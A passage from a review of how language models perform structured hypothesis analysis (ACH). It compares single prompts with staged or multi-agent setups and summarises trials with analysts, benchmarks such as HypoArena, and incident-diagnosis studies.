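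The counting rule causes this drift, not any habit of language models, and it can occur with one prompt or many. An ACH tool would have a similar problem if it rejected every hypothesis contradicted by two or more items of evidence. Suppose each item has a 5% chance of wrongly appearing to contradict the true explanation, independently of the others. The tool would reject that explanation about 3% of the time with six items and about 45% with 30.

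Heuer's ranking largely avoids this because it judges every hypothesis against the same evidence and doesn't rule one out after a fixed number of contradictions. A tool that collects a different list of evidence for each hypothesis, as Roberts's does, doesn't have this protection.

### Choosing how finely to divide the matrix

Wu recommends a single prompt when the sources are few, similar and uncontested. The database case has only six items, but they support different conclusions, so the choice is less clear. The table shows the calls needed to rate them against three hypotheses. It assumes that every call includes the full 2,000-token case file, and leaves out calls for listing the hypotheses or writing the conclusion.

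| Division of the work | Calls | Case-file tokens read | What the model rates in each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1 | 2,000 | The whole matrix |
| By hypothesis | 3 | 6,000 | All six items against one hypothesis |
| By item of evidence | 6 | 12,000 | One item against all three hypotheses |
| By cell | 18 | 36,000 | One item against one hypothesis |

With seven hypotheses and 30 items, rating each cell in a separate call would take 210 calls. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that such calls can run in parallel, so the wait need not grow in proportion to their number. The cost still rises, particularly for a reasoning model that writes a new hidden chain of thought in every call.

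Rating by hypothesis takes little compute, but it considers one explanation at a time, which Heuer warns against. A model that has just rated four items as consistent with the update hypothesis may be more likely to rate the fifth as consistent too.

Rating each cell in a separate call prevents one rating from influencing the next, but the ratings may not share a scale. The model might rate an item inconsistent in one call because it is somewhat surprising, but in another call use that rating only for something nearly impossible. The ranking would then depend partly on which call used the stricter standard. With a single prompt, the model has a chance to notice the discrepancy and apply the same standard throughout.

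Diagnostic value is also hard to judge one cell at a time. Suppose an item has a probability of 0.9 if the update is at fault and 0.5 if an intruder is. Separate calls might reasonably rate it consistent with both, which hides that it favours the update by almost two to one. Asking each call for a probability would preserve the difference, but only if the model used probabilities consistently across calls.

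One compromise, which the tools described so far do not use, is to rate each item of evidence in a separate call. Each of the six calls would compare one item against all the hypotheses, as Heuer's third step requires, without access to the ratings of other items. The software would still have to shuffle the order of the hypotheses and merge overlapping items beforehand.

A single prompt can also require the model to argue every side. In *Let's Argue Both Sides*, Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024) had nine models argue for and against each possible answer and then rank the arguments. At least one of the two versions of this method beat chain of thought in 47 of 81 combinations of model and task, though counting a win for either version made winning easier. On a task that involved judging the quality of arguments, both versions beat chain of thought with all nine models. The study didn't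 test separate calls.

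## Trials of competing-hypotheses methods with people and with models

The complaint about single-prompt ACH depends on the assumption that the method works when the analyst follows its steps in order. Researchers have tested that assumption only on people, with mixed results. The trials with language models were of related methods, but some involved the same task as the database case, which is to explain a failure from incomplete evidence.

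### Small trials with mixed results

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) reported an early trial for the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) published a journal article with the same title and the same four authors. The two almost certainly describe one experiment, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence.

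Most earlier research on confirmation bias had used abstract puzzles with a few items of evidence. This experiment used a longer analysis, closer to a criminal investigation or an intelligence problem. The participants were 24 professionals, half of whom had experience in intelligence analysis. ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those without that experience.

With 12 people in each half, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, ACH helps experienced intelligence analysts less, even though it was designed for analysts. They may already compare alternatives, which would leave ACH less to correct. They may also follow the steps without reconsidering a view they already hold.

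Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without ACH on a problem with known correct probabilities. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

Confirmation bias covers several habits. Dhami, Belton and Mandel list four that people attribute to analysts: ignoring alternative hypotheses, searching for support, drawing conclusions from supporting evidence alone, and keeping too much confidence in a hypothesis after the evidence for it no longer holds up. ACH could reduce one of these without affecting the others, so two trials that measure different habits can produce conflicting results without either being wrong.

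The layout of the matrix may affect confirmation bias. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found less bias when people saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns. Heuer's layout, which is the other way round, did not reduce the bias. In a second study, most of the Dutch military analysts tested did not show the bias, which would leave little for ACH to correct.

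There is less evidence than the number of papers suggests. Seven of the published experiments drew on only six groups of participants, and only three of those groups included intelligence analysts (12, 50 and 7 of them).

Artner, Girven and Bruce also found few relevant studies in their 2017 review for the research organisation RAND, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. In one of those studies, from 2000, analysts at US military intelligence centres used a structured method for comparing hypotheses. The method improved accuracy markedly in one of two experiments and had little effect in the other.

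### Teamwork, stakes and daily practice

Defenders of the method reply that these experiments don't reproduce the conditions it was designed for. Artner and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested individuals, whereas intelligence agencies use structured techniques to help groups of analysts work together. Laboratory participants also have little at stake, so they have less reason to take each step seriously than an analyst whose report could lead to military action.

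Both differences are real, but they don't show that ACH does better in practice. High stakes could make analysts more careful, or more reluctant to abandon a view they have already defended to their superiors.

Working in a group can also increase bias. In *The CACHE study* (2008), all participants used an online tool for ACH, alone or in a group. Bias fell substantially among people who worked alone and in groups whose members held different views. It grew in like-minded groups, which had started with a similar amount of bias. Since every participant used ACH, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to the method.

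Staged ACH usually sends every call to the same model, so the calls resemble a group of like-minded people. But separate contexts at least keep one call from influencing the next.

To see what analysts do in their daily work, Artner and colleagues also read 63 documents by US intelligence agencies. They found that 18 visibly used at least one structured technique, most often alternative scenarios. None of their descriptions mentions ACH. Some analysts may have used it without saying so, although nearly all the CIA papers in the main sample described their research design.

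The reviewers judged that the documents that used structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes, but did not check whether the conclusions were accurate. None of those documents used a technique to settle a factual question about the past or present, such as the engineers' question of why the database failed.

The trials with people therefore give no strong reason to expect that ACH will improve a model's analysis, but they don't rule it out. Heuer designed the matrix partly because people can't keep several hypotheses in mind at once, and a model with the whole case in its context has different limitations. A program can also make the model fill in every cell, which trained analysts may fail to do.

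### A pipeline of techniques on 988 cases

The largest comparison with language models uses HypoArena, a set of test cases that Zhong and colleagues built for *Before the Action*. They started from 988 finished documents, including journal articles, company filings, engineers' accounts of outages and official accident reports. GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models tested, removed the conclusions and kept the facts. Each model then had to propose hypotheses and give evidence or a plan for testing each one.

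Fifteen models worked on the cases in two ways. In a single pass, they wrote their hypotheses directly, though most could reason at length first. In the pipeline, they chose from the 12 analytic techniques, including ACH, and applied them in sequence.

A judge model compared two sets of hypotheses for the same case at a time, once in each order. Zhong and colleagues turned the verdicts into ratings with the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model. It gives each competitor i a strength sᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

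sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ + θ√(sᵢsⱼ))

where a larger θ means more ties. The ratings ran from about 1,308 to 1,652. With the pipeline, kimi-k2.5 gained 88 points and claude-opus-4.6 lost 58. Nine of the 15 models gained on average, and a model's strength in the single pass said almost nothing about whether it would gain.

Results differed sharply between subjects, which the averages do not show. The table, calculated from the full results, shows how many models did better or worse with the pipeline.

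| Subject | Hypotheses requested | Models that rose | Models that fell | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigations | Several | 12 | 3 | +27 |
| Financial analysis | Several | 11 | 4 | +19 |
| IT failures | Several | 10 | 5 | +20 |
| Machine learning | One | 5 | 10 | −19 |
| Social science | One | 4 | 11 | −21 |
| Biomedical science | One | 2 | 13 | −34 |

Most models gained on all three investigative subjects and lost on all three scientific ones. The subjects also differed in what the models had to submit, so the results can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the format. A pipeline that generates many ideas may help when the answer can include several of them and get in the way when the model must choose one. The gains are therefore only tentative evidence that the method would help with incident analysis.

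The gains also depend on the method of judging. Zhong and colleagues had the same judge score each set of hypotheses by itself, from 1 to 5. On that measure, 12 of the 15 models did worse with the pipeline, one did better, and two were unchanged to two decimal places. Even kimi-k2.5, which had gained 88 points, fell from 4.08 to 4.02. Zhong and colleagues prefer direct comparisons because the scores cluster near the top of the scale. Still, the gains are weak support for the pipeline because they disappear under another reasonable measure.

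### Hypotheses lost between stages

Zhong and colleagues read the models' intermediate work and found a problem they call candidate compression. Splitting the work into stages led a model to develop several plausible explanations, but in the last stage it submitted only a narrow selection of them. In the database case, a model might work out how the update, the disk and an intruder could each have caused the failure, then submit two versions of the update theory.

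They saw this in several of the traces they inspected, particularly in the pipeline, but they didn't count how often it happened. It doesn't explain the pattern in the table well, because losing hypotheses should hurt results most on subjects where the model may submit several, and the pipeline helped on those subjects.

A staged ACH tool can guard against the problem by using ordinary code to keep every hypothesis in the final ranking. The analyst then sees the rejected hypotheses too, as Heuer's seventh step requires.

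### What the ratings leave out

HypoArena doesn't isolate the effect of ACH. The models chose their own techniques, so a gain may have come from brainstorming or from a timeline of events. The single pass was a direct request for hypotheses. Like the experiment that the wiki's contributors proposed, the comparison lacks a single-prompt ACH condition between the direct request and the staged pipeline. The stages also shared their intermediate results, so an early preference could affect later stages.

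The judge rated how well the hypotheses fitted and used the evidence, not whether they were true. Zhong and colleagues entered one anonymous competitor whose hypotheses came from the original documents, and it finished eighth out of 31. For safety investigations, its instructions were to approach the accident from a different angle than the official probable cause, so beating it doesn't show that a model found the real cause.

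Experts in three subjects ranked the models in nearly the same order as the judge model did, with an overall rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means an identical order). The correlation was only 0.53 in biomedical science, the subject on which the pipeline did worst. A second judge model agreed closely with the first on the overall ranking, but it rated only the single-pass answers.

### Hiding a suspected cause from most of the analysts

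The outcome of the study of Volvo's driverless trucks is easier to check, because engineers had already fixed the faults. In early experiments, Seegers and colleagues saw a single agent fixate on causes suggested in the failure report and settle too quickly on the first plausible explanation. Their system therefore shows the suggested cause to only one of its separate analysts. The single agent's behavior is close to the complaint about single-prompt ACH, but like Roberts, Seegers and colleagues give no counts.

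They tested the system on 12 past incidents that they had not used to develop it. For comparison, they ran a single agent with the same model (Claude Sonnet 5), tools and copy of the code. Each produced three ranked hypotheses per incident. The table shows the number of incidents in which each one's hypotheses pointed to code that the real fix had changed.

| Result | Separate analysts | Single agent |
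|---|---|---|
| Faulty module in the top three | 11 | 9 |
| Faulty file in the top three | 10 | 8 |
| Faulty function in the top three | 6 | 4 |
| Faulty file in the first hypothesis | 8 | 6 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

Taking the most precise match in each incident, the separate analysts did better in four, worse in two and equally well in six. If the two systems were equally good, the separate analysts would win at least four of six unequal cases with probability

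(15 + 6 + 1) / 64 ≈ 0.34

Chance alone would produce a result this favourable about a third of the time. Nine runs of the single agent also cost the same as one run of the larger system, and Seegers and colleagues did not test whether pooling those runs would do as well.

### When the reporter was wrong, and when the reporter helped

One incident shows the effect a suggested cause can have. A truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp that represented a forbidden drop, but in some repeat runs it drove onto the ramp. The person who reported the incident had seen the truck briefly exceed the limit and blamed the speed control for lacking hysteresis, a margin that keeps a control from switching back and forth around a threshold.

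Hysteresis was indeed missing, but from another component, which searched for undrivable ground only below a certain speed. The brief excess speed had switched that search off. Like the reporter, the single agent placed the fault in the speed control in all three of its hypotheses, while an analyst that had not been given the reporter's theory found the actual fault.

That analyst succeeded partly because the neutral version of the report still mentioned the excess speed. If the system had removed this observation along with the theory, the analyst could not have traced the fault. Likewise, someone who leaves "probably the update again" out of most of the calls still needs to include the fact that an update went in at 02:00.

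The correct hypothesis came third in the final ranking. The formula gives higher scores to explanations that several analysts reach independently, and only one analyst had reached the correct hypothesis.

In another incident, the reporter's theory was useful. The analyst assigned to examine it produced a hypothesis that no other analyst found, and both experts gave it the highest mark. Deleting the theory altogether would have lost that hypothesis.

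A third incident counts against the idea that a suggestion forces the conclusion. After a safety stop during a rollover test, a truck finished dumping its load while still tilted. The reporter wrongly suspected the fixed unloading spot. The single agent read this theory too, but it named the correct function in its first hypothesis and didn't take up the reporter's idea until its third. Its explanation was incomplete because it missed that restarting the truck had reset a safety check.

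### Two experts, two verdicts

An analyst can find the right file without explaining the failure, so two engineers from the software team rated the separate analysts' hypotheses against the known fix. The first engineer accepted at least one of the top three hypotheses in nine incidents, and the second did so in only four. They gave a hypothesis the same score 31% of the time, but the second accepted nothing that the first had rejected, so they differed mainly in strictness.

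In three incidents, the system named a file or module that the fix had changed, but neither expert accepted its explanation. The experts didn't rate the single agent's hypotheses. The study therefore shows only that separate analysts pointed to the right code slightly more often, not that they explain failures better.

It also cannot show that hiding the theory caused that difference, because only six of the 12 reports contained a theory. The larger system also had more computing time, several diagnostic methods and a separate model to rate the results. None of its analysts used ACH, although each had to record evidence against its own hypothesis or state that it had found none.

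### Anchoring in simulated cloud failures

Seegers and colleagues justify their design partly by citing a much larger study. They say it found that an agent rarely abandons an early theory or a hint adopted from the prompt, even when later evidence contradicts it, but the study supports a narrower conclusion.

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, ran 48,000 diagnoses of failures in two cloud systems, using six open models with 3 to 104 billion parameters. Each model received a list of alerts and had to name three ranked causes. The prompt didn't include a person's theory of the cause, so the study didn't test whether models adopt a hint.

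The researchers had GPT-5 read 3,073 of the written traces and label them using a list of 16 reasoning failures. One was anchoring, which they define as fixing on one hypothesis too early and neglecting the alternatives. Another was failing to revise a claim when later evidence contradicted it. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the labelled traces and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

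Riddell and colleagues plot how often each failure occurred, but their main text does not include a percentage for anchoring or the rate at which agents changed course. Anchoring and related faults were consistently more common in Llama 3.2 and Command R+ than in the Qwen models.

What they do measure is the link between each failure and a wrong diagnosis. If p₁ is the share of correct answers among traces with the failure and p₀ the share among those without it, then

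risk difference = p₁ − p₀

relative risk = p₁ / p₀

For anchoring, the difference in accuracy was below −0.15 and the ratio was below 0.55. A hypothetical model that is right 40% of the time without anchoring and 20% with it has a difference of −0.20 and a ratio of 0.50. Failing to revise a contradicted claim was about as strongly linked to lower accuracy.

This makes anchoring a good warning sign, but it doesn't show that anchoring caused the errors. A confusing incident might lead a model both to stick to one idea and to get the answer wrong. The anchoring label also describes only what the model wrote. As the experiments on hidden hints showed, a written trace can leave out what led to the answer, and a trace that discusses many alternatives may still come from a model that never seriously considered them.

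Requiring every model to submit three causes did not prevent anchoring. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often added a second and third hypothesis on weak evidence because the task called for three. An ACH prompt that asks for a fixed number of hypotheses could likewise produce one serious explanation and two included only to be rejected.

### One pass against a longer investigation

The same study compared a single pass with two step-by-step methods. In one, the agent alternated between reasoning and using tools to inspect the system. In the other, it wrote a plan and then carried it out. The table shows how often the three hypotheses included the correct place and type of fault on the easier of the two systems, where guessing would succeed 6% of the time.

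| Model | Single pass | Reason and inspect | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen 3 (4 billion) | 34% | 29% | 3% |
| Qwen 3 (32 billion) | 36% | 35% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 29% | 31% | 29% |
| Command R+ (104 billion) | 27% | 26% | 20% |

Working in steps rarely helped, and planning first badly hurt the results of the two smallest models, which usually hit errors or the step limit before finishing. On the harder system, no combination exceeded 9%. The step-by-step agents sometimes gave better accounts of how a fault had spread, though. With Llama 3.3 on the easier system, the share of cases with at least one path that could exist in the system rose from 61% in a single pass to 78% with a plan.

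Like the pipeline in HypoArena, these agents kept their earlier work in context. The results show that more steps aren't enough to improve a diagnosis, but not what would happen if each step had a separate context. The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the larger ones handled planning much better.

### A matrix that favoured neither side

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a language model's matrix produced no winner, though it should normally produce one if the model is forcing evidence to fit a conclusion. The paper's program lets a person and a language model build an argument together from a set of documents. The user enters competing claims, and the program rates each item of evidence as supporting, attacking or neutral towards each claim. It shows the ratings in a matrix modelled on ACH, with the items that best distinguish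 between the claims at the top.

In their example, an analyst asks whether the United States can close its supply gap in rare-earth magnets within five years. The analyst enters two judgements, that it can and that it cannot, and compares them with five public assessments. Most of the evidence concerns conditions that both sides accept, such as limited domestic production and reliance on China. The matrix gives neither judgement much support, and the analyst's main finding is that the evidence does not separate the two.

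This reading is sensible. If today's reliance on China is equally likely whether or not the gap closes in five years, it has no diagnostic value, so a summary should not list it as a reason for pessimism.

The analyst then wrote down what would help decide between the judgements, mainly whether the US and its allies could expand processing and magnet production fast enough. This is Heuer's last step, and it is more useful when the matrix is inconclusive, because the analyst then knows what to look for next.

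The example is a demonstration by the program's designers, not a trial. They didn't compare it with a single prompt, and the person had supplied both judgements, so the model never had to choose a conclusion of its own. A matrix that favours neither judgement can also come from a model that misses real differences between them. The analyst could check for this by adding an invented item that clearly favours one side, such as a new US plant that already makes enough magnets to replace the Chinese imports. If the ratings still didn't separate the two judgements, the problem would be the model rather than the evidence.
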